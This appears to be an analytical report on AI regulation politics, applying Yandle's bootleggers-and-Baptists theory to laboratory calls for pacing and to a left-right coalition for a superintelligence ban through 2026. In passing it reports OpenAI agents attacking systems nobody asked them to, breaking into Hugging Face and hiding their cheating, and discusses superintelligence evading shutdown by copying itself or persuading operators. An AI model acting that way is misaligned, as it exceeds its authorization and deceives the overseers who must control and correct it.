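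1. Firms want protection from competition, new technology and losses, and a carefully written regulation can provide it.
2. Politicians can't easily defend a law that enriches a few firms. Moral campaigners supply a reason that voters respect.
3. Politicians also need money to get elected. Firms can supply it year after year out of the profits they expect from the rule.
4. Regulators like simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong.
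5. Firms care about the details. A bootlegger wants a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not on drinking it.

Yandle adds in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that lasting regulation of this kind needs both campaigners and firms, and that the firms can rely on the campaigners to watch for violations.

Yandle's theory explains how a rule passes with support from both moral campaigners and firms that stand to profit from it. The campaigners can be sincere, and even right, and the two groups never have to meet. This is another case of agreement without shared reasons. It differs from ordinary lobbying, in which a firm asks for a favor on its own behalf and needs no moral campaign. It also differs from regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate, which can happen long after the campaign has ended.

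### The scrubber requirement

Burning coal releases sulfur dioxide, and a scrubber removes it from a power plant's exhaust. In the early 1970s, a new plant could emit up to 1.2 pounds of the gas per million British thermal units of heat in its coal. It could meet that limit with low-sulfur coal, much of which came from the West. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make new plants remove a percentage of the sulfur dioxide, whatever coal they burned. The Environmental Protection Agency later set the figure at 70 to 90 percent, which in practice required a scrubber.

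Suppose an eastern coal produces 5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million units of heat and a western coal produces 1 pound.

| | Eastern coal | Western coal |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions without a scrubber | 5 pounds | 1 pound |
| Old rule | Needs a scrubber | Complies without one |
| New rule | Needs a scrubber, emits 0.5 pounds | Needs a scrubber, emits 0.3 pounds |

Under the old rule, a power company might pay to ship coal from Wyoming to Ohio because doing so saved the cost of a scrubber. The new rule took away that saving, so eastern mines kept customers they would have lost. Yandle notes that eastern high-sulfur coal interests and most environmental groups celebrated, while western miners and electricity customers had no reason to. Some people who wanted clean air had no reason to either, because the new rule made new plants more expensive, which gave power companies a reason to keep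 old, dirtier ones running.

In 1990 Congress dropped the percentage requirement and created a market in sulfur dioxide permits, which let each company choose the cheapest way to cut emissions. The Environmental Defense Fund, a large environmental group, had helped design the market. So an alliance of this kind can also end because the campaigners come to prefer a different rule.

### Whether the theory can explain any outcome

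Almost every regulation helps some firm, so anyone who looks for a bootlegger will usually find one, and we learn little about a particular regulation by finding one. If Congress had kept the old sulfur rule, a believer in the theory could have called the western mines the bootleggers. Yandle wrote in 1999 that once people know the theory, they see bootleggers and Baptists "everywhere." Dudley (2018), recounting their own years in government in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, calls the phenomenon universal.

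A better test of the interest-group explanation compares it with an alternative. Libecap (2024), in *Where's Coase?*, asks whether the centralized rules in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, 1977 and 1990 and the main US fishing and endangered species laws arose because interest groups sought income at others' expense, or because the rules reduced the cost of getting everyone affected to bargain. Legislators could have required scrubbers simply because inspectors can easily check whether a plant has one.

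One of the eight cases seems to contradict Yandle's claim that lasting regulation needs both moral advocates and businesses that profit from it. Since 2010, the Federal Reserve has had to disclose who receives its emergency loans, though no industry obviously profits from the disclosure. The theory could be defended on the grounds that it is about rules for businesses, while the disclosure rule binds a central bank. But many environmental rules also passed even though most of the companies they covered objected. The theory is probably more useful for predicting what a commercial ally will do next than for explaining why a law exists.

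### When a commercial ally leaves

A firm backs a coalition's demand as long as that is its most profitable option. Suppose a strong rule would earn a firm $10 billion and has a 20 percent chance of passing, while a weaker one would earn it $6 billion and has a 60 percent chance. The expected gains are $2 billion and $3.6 billion, so if the firm can afford only one campaign, it will switch to the weaker rule. The campaigners may consider that rule nearly worthless, and would then have to oppose it without the firm's money.

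Several commercial allies in the eight cases behaved this way. Google settled for weaker net neutrality rules in 2010, and the main trade group for organic food endorsed the weaker federal GMO label in 2016. Netflix, by contrast, left the net neutrality campaign because it no longer needed any rule. Parts retailers and independent repair shops have stayed with right to repair, probably because they would have little to sell under a law that kept parts and data from them. The nuclear freeze had no major commercial ally, but substitute proposals still drew away some of its support in Congress.

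### Andreessen's accusation

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. The next month the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen 2023). He casts people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and AI executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. He argues that the executives want a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors," protected from start-ups and open-source models, which anyone can download.

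Andreessen also claims that the bootleggers usually win, citing the biggest banks' continued growth after the Dodd-Frank law of 2010. But that growth doesn't show that the banks designed the law. They lobbied against much of it, and they could grow partly because the Senate had rejected a limit on their size.

Andreessen, who makes this accusation, has a financial interest too. His firm, a16z, backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME, and a licensing system that favored OpenAI could hurt those companies. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* repeats the accusation against advocacy groups and gives it as the reason the firm built its own political program. Andreessen concedes that identifying people's motives is not enough and that their arguments need an answer.

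### The laboratories ask to slow down

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that leaders of the four biggest American AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on September 12, 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay that morning, and Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said during the day that they agreed.

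Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
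- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

The second step looks the most like Andreessen's cartel, because competitors would agree on how fast to improve their products. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." The investor Chamath Palihapitiya replied that the essay made a case for concentrating power in Anthropic.

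David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's AI czar and still advised the White House, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down on their own. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture." Two days later he objected to Amodei's request for an exemption from antitrust law, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*. Sacks said companies had a basic duty to make safe products and should not bargain for favors in return. He supported independent audits and agreed with Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that AI companies should be liable for harm their models cause. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" an Anthropic researcher's public resignation over AI risk.

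Critics of the industry were also suspicious. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls the executives' warnings a misdirection play. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) questions Sacks's motives too, saying that he has extensive AI investments and steered policy to the industry's benefit.

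### How the laboratories answered

Amodei anticipated the charge of regulatory capture in his essay, writing that Anthropic had long argued for regulation even when people accused it of this. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators whether or not its competitors did. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models. Such a law could block Anthropic's own products. Amodei announced on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

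Sacks's dare is a poor test of sincerity. A laboratory may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, because its competitors would take the lead and the danger would arrive almost as soon. A six-week delay is also weak evidence of sincerity, since it does a leading company little harm. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Karpf complained in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share sale, which went ahead in November.

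### Who would gain from a license, a pause or a ban

Since motives are hard to observe, the likely effects of each rule are a better guide.

| Rule | Leading laboratories | Smaller developers |
|---|---|---|
| License for advanced models | Gain if every developer bears the same cost | Pay that cost out of much less revenue |
| Temporary pause | Keep selling current models and save on training, but may lose their lead | Can catch up, unless the pause covers them too |
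| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Lose their most valuable future products | Can eventually match the leaders at the legal limit |

Suppose a license requires tests and audits that cost $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. Developers of open-source models might not qualify at all, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. But if only the largest models needed a license, the leading laboratories would pay for the tests and audits and the start-ups wouldn't. As with the scrubbers, who benefits depends on how the rule is written.

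A pause is harder to judge because its effect on competition depends on what it stops. If it stopped work only on models more capable than today's best, the leading developers would have to wait while others caught up. If it froze every developer at its current level, it would protect the leaders' positions and let them spend less on racing one another. An antitrust exemption for this second kind of pause would deserve the most suspicion.

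A permanent ban offers the leaders much less. Karpf cites a report that Anthropic expected to tell investors about more than $30 trillion in potential revenue, and AI would presumably have to do far more kinds of work than it does now to earn close to that. A ban would also stop the leaders from staying ahead by building better models. Once several competitors had reached the legal limit, they would have to compete mainly on price. The exception is a ban that defines superintelligence as something far beyond what the companies plan to build. A laboratory could support that ban, give up almost nothing, and take credit for restraint.

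### What this means for the campaign for a ban

The laboratories have not asked for a permanent ban. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the five principles that Amodei now proposes for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. The accusation of self-interest is therefore plausible against some versions of licensing or coordinated pacing, but much weaker against people who want superintelligence banned. Andreessen replies that anyone who earns a salary for warning about AI is a bootlegger too, but that reasoning would apply equally to anyone a16z pays to argue against regulation.

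A more serious possibility is that campaigners for a ban create alarm and the laboratories use it to get a license they can accept. This could happen without anyone being dishonest. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, and mentions Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban as the more extreme alternative. Licensing would then be a substitute for the ban, and the laboratories could pay to promote it.

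The campaign for a ban can expect little money from the leading AI companies, so it will depend on donors and members. Its opponents are richer. A former venture capitalist writes in *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* that a handful of billionaires are together spending at least $100 million on politics, apparently to hold back debate about AI regulation. But because the campaign won't depend on the companies' money, it can't lose that money if Congress offers them a license.

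## The coalition against superintelligence up to December 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build and control it safely, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories formed a left-right single-issue coalition. They included Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

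By December 2026 the alliance had a bill in Congress, but the bill's known sponsors were all from the left, and no ban had become law. The alliance has existed under only one president and one Congress. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, so the four tests of durability can only measure the alliance as it was before that change.

### Three events with one organizer

The institute helped coordinate a much broader Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes the declaration's 34 principles and its unusual mix of signatories. Bannon and Beck signed again, alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Ralph Nader. The declaration calls for labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, and criminal liability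 for executives whose products cause serious harm.

The long list probably made the declaration easier to sign, because a union and a church group could each find something in it they cared about. For the same reason, a signature is weak evidence that the signer would fight for a ban on superintelligence, since an actors' union, for example, may worry more about AI-generated actors.

On September 15, 2026, the institute brought Bernie Sanders and Bannon to the same stage in Washington for a Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders said that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie." *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that the speakers largely agreed that AI needed stronger safeguards, but did not agree on which ones.

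The same organizer was behind all three events, which gave the alliance a consistent message and money for advertising, including an $8 million campaign in five states. But this also makes it hard to tell how much the left and right would do together without that organizer. The surveillance reformers, by contrast, had members of Congress from both parties who wrote bills together year after year.

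### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and released it on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would do four main things:

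- Permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence.
- Pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules.
- After the pause, require companies to submit plans before they develop an advanced system and to get approval before they release it.
- Tell the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements against superintelligence.

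Violating the bill could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Employees could also be banned from the industry for 10 years. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that the head of the department would have full access to the laboratories' buildings and computer systems, and would decide which systems count as advanced.

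The definition of superintelligence matters most because it determines what the ban covers. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

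The word "match" makes this definition broader than the usual one, because researchers call AI that only equals people at most tasks artificial general intelligence. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might already qualify. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which include the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The OpenAI agents that broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July had tried to hide their cheating. On a strict reading, the ban might therefore cover models that companies already have.

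Someone who signed the 2025 statement could oppose this bill without contradicting themselves. The statement concerned superintelligence, which nobody had built yet, and it allowed for the prohibition to be lifted, whereas Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban. Supporters of the bill can answer that a ban has to cover systems somewhat less capable than the dangerous ones, since a laboratory may not know what a system can do until it has trained it.

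### Who supports the bill

The members Wilkins names as promoting the bill are Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and two House Democrats, Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants the ban and the pause at the "top of the Democratic agenda." Wilkins mentions no Republican supporter and says moderate Democrats may not support the bill either.

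Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who once worked for FreedomWorks and now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, came close to endorsing it. He said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously," but that the country needed "a more measured approach." ITIF, a technology think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake" that would hold back medical research and keep costs high for families (ITIF 2026).

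Public figures on the left and right have endorsed a prohibition, so the alliance passes the members test outside Congress. It doesn't yet pass inside Congress, where the Amash amendment and the early net neutrality campaign both had Republican supporters.

Supporters of the bill are also presenting it in a way that risks partisan capture. According to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026), progressives consider it a top priority for Democrats who might run for president in 2028. Making it a campaign priority may be the quickest way to get a ban into a party platform, but it would also make it harder for a Republican to support one, particularly when Sanders calls President Trump's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing."

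### A treaty with China or a quarantine of it

At the assembly, Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted the United States to first "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" from the Chinese Communist Party, denying it American chips and all other American technology, and then turn to rules at home.

Both proposals are meant to answer the objection that China would keep going if the United States stopped. A treaty would bind both countries, but China would have to agree to it, inspectors would have to be able to check compliance, and two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. A quarantine would not need China's consent, but it could only slow Chinese developers, not stop them, and it would give Xi less reason to sign an agreement.

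The two proposals are compatible in principle. During the Cold War, the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms treaties with it. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has called for both an AI pause and a chip ban, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But Sanders wants talks now, while Bannon wants China cut off before Americans accept limits of their own. They could sign a joint statement without agreeing on which comes first, but a bill would have to settle the order.

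### Trump's opposition

Trump wants the United States to build superintelligence first. At the United Nations in September, he repeated his objection to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins."

On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term artificial intelligence with "Super Intelligence." The order changed only the name, but campaigners may now have to explain that they don't want to ban everything the government calls "Super Intelligence." The same day the White House published an accord with AI companies that relies on their own safeguards, outside audits and board oversight. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites a report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta started the discussions and circulated some of the language. The accord created no regulator but left room for later legislation.

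Some Republicans and Trump allies want stricter rules than the president does. In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 others signed a letter asking Trump to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI systems before their release. The conservative group Humans First organized the letter, according to Straight Arrow's *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a federal program to evaluate the risks of advanced AI. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana backed a bill requiring developers to install a way for people to shut their systems down, but the Senate blocked it in September 2026.

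These proposals would impose real duties on AI companies, but none of them is a ban. Bannon hopes to persuade Trump to use presidential power against the industry, while Casar wants Congress to write limits into law. A Republican who follows Bannon's approach therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the president that Sanders and Casar don't have.

### Milder bills with sponsors in both parties

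On the day Sanders announced the ban, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. The bill would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for identifying AI agents, monitoring them and withdrawing their access to computer systems. Common Dreams points out that the guidelines would be voluntary.

The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, goes further. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain a way to suspend them or shut them down (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The secretaries of homeland security and commerce and the director of national intelligence could step in if a system was causing harm.

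Some supporters of a ban might accept a kill switch instead. A reliable way to turn off today's agents might satisfy people who mainly worry about them breaking into computers, but it wouldn't satisfy those who expect superintelligence to outwit its operators, because such a system might copy itself elsewhere or persuade people not to turn it off. Steinhauser, who wouldn't endorse the ban, supports the Kill Switch Act.

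Sponsors of milder measures also benefit from comparison with the ban. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, complains that Washington too often treats doing nothing and banning AI altogether as the only options. After the election, he joined Moran and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, to launch a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. Compared with a proposal that carries 20-year prison sentences, their "targeted solutions" may look moderate to members who would otherwise have resisted any regulation.

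### What the polls measure

Voters in both parties are worried about AI, but most polls cover its speed or trust in the people in charge of it, not a ban. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024 and February 2026. Axios also published a poll with Harris in 2026.

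| What respondents said | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly in the United States | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| Little or no confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively | Pew, 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| The same | Pew, February 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will develop and use AI responsibly | Pew, 2024 | 59% | 60% |
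| The same | Pew, February 2026 | 65% | 53% |
| My opinion of AI has become more positive in the past year | Axios Harris, 2026 | 35% | 44% |

Only a narrow majority of Republicans answered "too quickly". AP-NORC's margin of error is 2.9 points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so the true share could be close to half. The parties are also 22 points apart, much further than they were on GMO labels (7 points) and net neutrality (8 points).

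Pew's surveys show how quickly opinion can change with the presidency. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt that the government could regulate AI in 2024, under President Biden, but Democrats are more likely to doubt it under Trump. People may have been judging the president as much as the government's ability to regulate. That is awkward for supporters of a ban, because many Democrats who want strict rules don't trust the current administration to enforce them.

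Republicans and Democrats have also grown further apart in their opinions of OpenAI. Its reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's scores differed by only 1 point between the parties, though its public dispute with the Trump administration over military uses of its models may have made some Republicans like it less and some Democrats like it more. The widening gap for OpenAI fits the research on party cues, but it could also be because younger voters, who lean Democratic, are more worried about their jobs.

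Neither party yet has a clear lead in voters' trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Similar shares of both parties' supporters wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. They differed more on the importance of competing with other countries.

Competition with China also makes people who fear AI less willing to stop it. A Politico poll in September found that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that they were divided over whether to slow down if the United States might fall behind as a result. Trump's voters were especially likely to value staying ahead.

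A survey that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement came closer to asking about a ban. About 64 percent of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The first position might also suit someone who wants strict testing. The institute was also campaigning for a ban, so a neutral pollster might have worded the question differently.

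The alliance therefore narrowly passes the voters test on the claim that AI is moving too fast. The evidence doesn't show that a majority of either party supports a permanent ban. A useful poll would describe the Sanders-Casar bill, include the argument about China, and report answers by party, much as the University of Maryland did for net neutrality.

### What the midterms tested

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, after a campaign in which AI was a prominent issue. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused political groups at $72.3 million, including $27.9 million by groups opposed to strict regulation.

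The two largest networks each supported candidates from both parties. Leading the Future wants a single federal law to override state AI laws. Much of its money comes from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of a16z and from OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife. The Public First network, which received $40 million from Anthropic, wants binding safety rules. The table covers the general-election races that Gage describes, leaving out the safe seats where Leading the Future supported candidates.

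| Network | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won 1 of 1 | Won 0 of 3 |
| Public First | Won 4 of 4 | Won 1 of 5 |

In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who beat the Republican whom Public First supported. If voters had chosen mainly on AI, Public First's Republicans should have done much better than Leading the Future's. The simplest explanation for both networks' records is that 2026 was a good year for Democrats, who flipped more than 40 House seats.

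Two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted 10 candidates, 9 of them Republicans, and report that all 10 lost. They count 11 defeats because Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, was on both lists. Gage warns that the effect of their spending is hard to separate from the national swing.

No group in these contests made a ban on superintelligence its main demand. According to Gage, the populist groups think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself, which is almost the opposite of the case for a ban. Their success was a warning to candidates who take the industry's money, but it didn't show that voters would support a candidate for wanting to stop superintelligence.

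The results of local votes on data centers are harder to attribute to the swing. Voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 measures in 10 states, and they were judging a proposal rather than a party's candidate. Strong Democratic turnout may have widened the margins, but it can hardly explain such a one-sided record. However, the measures were probably in places where opposition was already strong, and many voters were thinking about their electricity bills. The votes show that left and right will unite against data centers, which is useful to campaigners for a superintelligence ban, though a ban is a different demand.

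### The alliance's one clear victory

The alliance won its biggest vote before it began campaigning for a superintelligence ban. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, 130 Republican state legislators, 129 Democrats and one independent signed a letter objecting to the provision. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed it.

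Not all of the 99 senators opposed preemption. Ted Cruz, who had championed the provision, voted to remove it once it was clear that it would fail, then kept working with the White House on another attempt. That September, a House bill proposed a temporary moratorium on some state AI laws, but it had not got past committee by the end of the year, according to Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025). In December 2025 Trump tried to bypass Congress with an executive order, in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them.

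The opponents of preemption passed the enactment test for blocking coalitions. They have also passed the survival test so far, since Congress has not revived the moratorium and states continue to pass and enforce AI laws. Campaigners can therefore still seek stronger state laws, which is how right to repair advanced. But a superintelligence ban in one state would do less than a repair law, because a laboratory could train its models elsewhere.

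The election hasn't ended the fight over preemption. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Democrats may want such a standard too, and the industry would probably accept one only if it limited what states can do.

### Plans for the new Congress

The Democrats who will run Congress have mostly announced measures milder than a ban. Chuck Schumer, who is likely to become majority leader again, said protection from rising energy costs was one of his priorities. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts plans bills to require independent testing of leading models and to make companies liable for harm, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*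 (2026) describes how Senate Democrats are debating ways to act fast. Slotkin wants a committee of both parties and both chambers, modeled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946.

Schumer will control which bills reach the Senate floor, as he did when the tech antitrust bill expired without a vote. Sanders has asked colleagues to treat AI as a national emergency, and Casar wants to make AI executives testify under oath. Hearings are the easiest thing for supporters of a ban to get, because they need only a committee chair's support.

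Passing a ban would be far harder. Democrats, counting independents, held 47 Senate seats before the election and gained 7. If they lost none of their own, they will have 54. Even if every Democrat voted yes, they would need 6 Republicans to end debate on a bill and 13 to override a veto. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, thinks AI legislation is more likely than most people expect, because Democrats could attach it to bills that Congress must pass, or a crisis could overcome Trump's opposition. Thomas Massie, who helped lead the surveillance reformers and leaves Congress in January, doubts that members will "ever bite the hand that feeds" them. He says change would have to come from a president.

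## Whether past coalitions are a fair guide to this one

The history of left-right coalitions suggests a short argument against the alliance for a superintelligence ban:

1. Such coalitions usually lose one side once a president or party leader takes a position on their demand.
2. The superintelligence alliance is a coalition of the same kind.
3. Leaders have begun to take positions on a ban.
4. The alliance will therefore probably split before it wins one.

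### How little eight cases prove

Of the eight cases, the nuclear freeze best fits the claim that leaders split these coalitions, because Republican support slipped as Reagan fought the proposal and Democrats adopted it. The other cases fit less well. Net neutrality had only a handful of Republican votes in Congress even before Obama took it up. Supporters of the TikTok law went quiet in both parties, and right to repair kept support from both sides after Presidents Biden and Trump each endorsed it. Most of the other coalitions fell short for reasons that had little to do with a leader's position, such as a weaker federal law or a vote that was never held. The cases better support the looser claim that few of these coalitions both stay together and win much of what they ask for.

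Surveillance reform and right to repair come closest to doing both. If those two count as lasting, the success rate is two in eight, or 25 percent, but so few cases leave the true rate very uncertain. One way to measure that uncertainty is to start by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely (a uniform prior), then calculate how probable the actual result would be at each rate. If the true rate were 25 percent, exactly two coalitions in eight would last about 31 percent of the time. At a true rate of 5 percent, this would happen about 5 percent of the time, and at 75 percent, less than half a percent of the time.

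Weighting every possible rate by how well it predicts the observed two in eight gives an average of (2 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 30 percent. On these assumptions, there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate lies between roughly 7 and 60 percent. The eight cases are therefore compatible with nearly all such coalitions failing or with more than half lasting. Counting the Federal Reserve's disclosure rule and the federal GMO label as lasting gains would make it four in eight, raising the estimate to 50 percent and the range to between 21 and 79 percent.

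Even these wide ranges are too narrow, because the calculation treats the eight coalitions as independent, random draws. All eight are well known, which could bias the estimate in either direction. The sample leaves out coalitions that collapsed before anyone noticed them, as well as those that quietly passed an uncontroversial law. Several of the eight also faced the same Congresses and the same president, so they provide less information than eight unrelated cases would.

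### How a superintelligence ban differs

A ban on superintelligence would need much more enforcement than a law requiring food labels or repair manuals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, proposes a treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Because the two countries don't trust each other, each would have to be able to check that the other was complying.

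Limiting computing power would not be enough for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less of it. Suppose a treaty caps training at one-sixteenth of the computing power thought to be dangerous. If better algorithms halve the required power each year, after four years the legal limit would be enough to train a dangerous system. The proposal therefore also bans some AI research and work on more efficient chips.

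*The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same plan, proposes moving every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centers. People could keep using today's AI systems freely. But if someone had already created a catastrophically dangerous system, governments would also have to monitor how people ran it, even on small clusters. The longer a ban takes to pass, the more intrusive it may have to be, which could drive away conservatives who fear government power as much as they fear AI.

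The ban's need for foreign agreement is less unusual. The nuclear freeze needed Moscow's agreement, and a clean sale of TikTok needed Beijing's. Neither coalition got the agreement it wanted, so this similarity supports the pessimistic argument.

The severity of the feared harm is a better reason to expect a different outcome. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone have a stronger motive to defy their party than people who want a label on corn syrup. But the nuclear freeze movement declined even though its supporters feared nuclear war. Also, not everyone in the potential AI coalition fears extinction. The labor writer Brian Merchant said that Bernie Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left," according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

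The AI executives' own warnings make it harder for politicians to dismiss the fear as ignorance of the technology. But some potential allies distrust the executives. In September 2026 the digital rights group Fight for the Future responded to them with a statement titled *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). And the executives want a slower pace rather than a ban.

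### Separate platforms on the left and right

President Trump has come out against stopping superintelligence, and Democratic leaders in Congress have not adopted a ban as party policy, so the argument's third premise is partly true. But Trump spoke before the proposed ban had any known Republican sponsor in Congress, so the alliance had none to lose. Outside Congress, Steve Bannon and other conservatives have kept campaigning for tighter controls on AI.

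The left and right are diverging over remedies. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that Guardrails Action threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who would not commit to safety regulations. Nine days later, the conservative group Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions, according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*. Progressives who want a treaty with China, or who support immigration, would find that platform hard to endorse.

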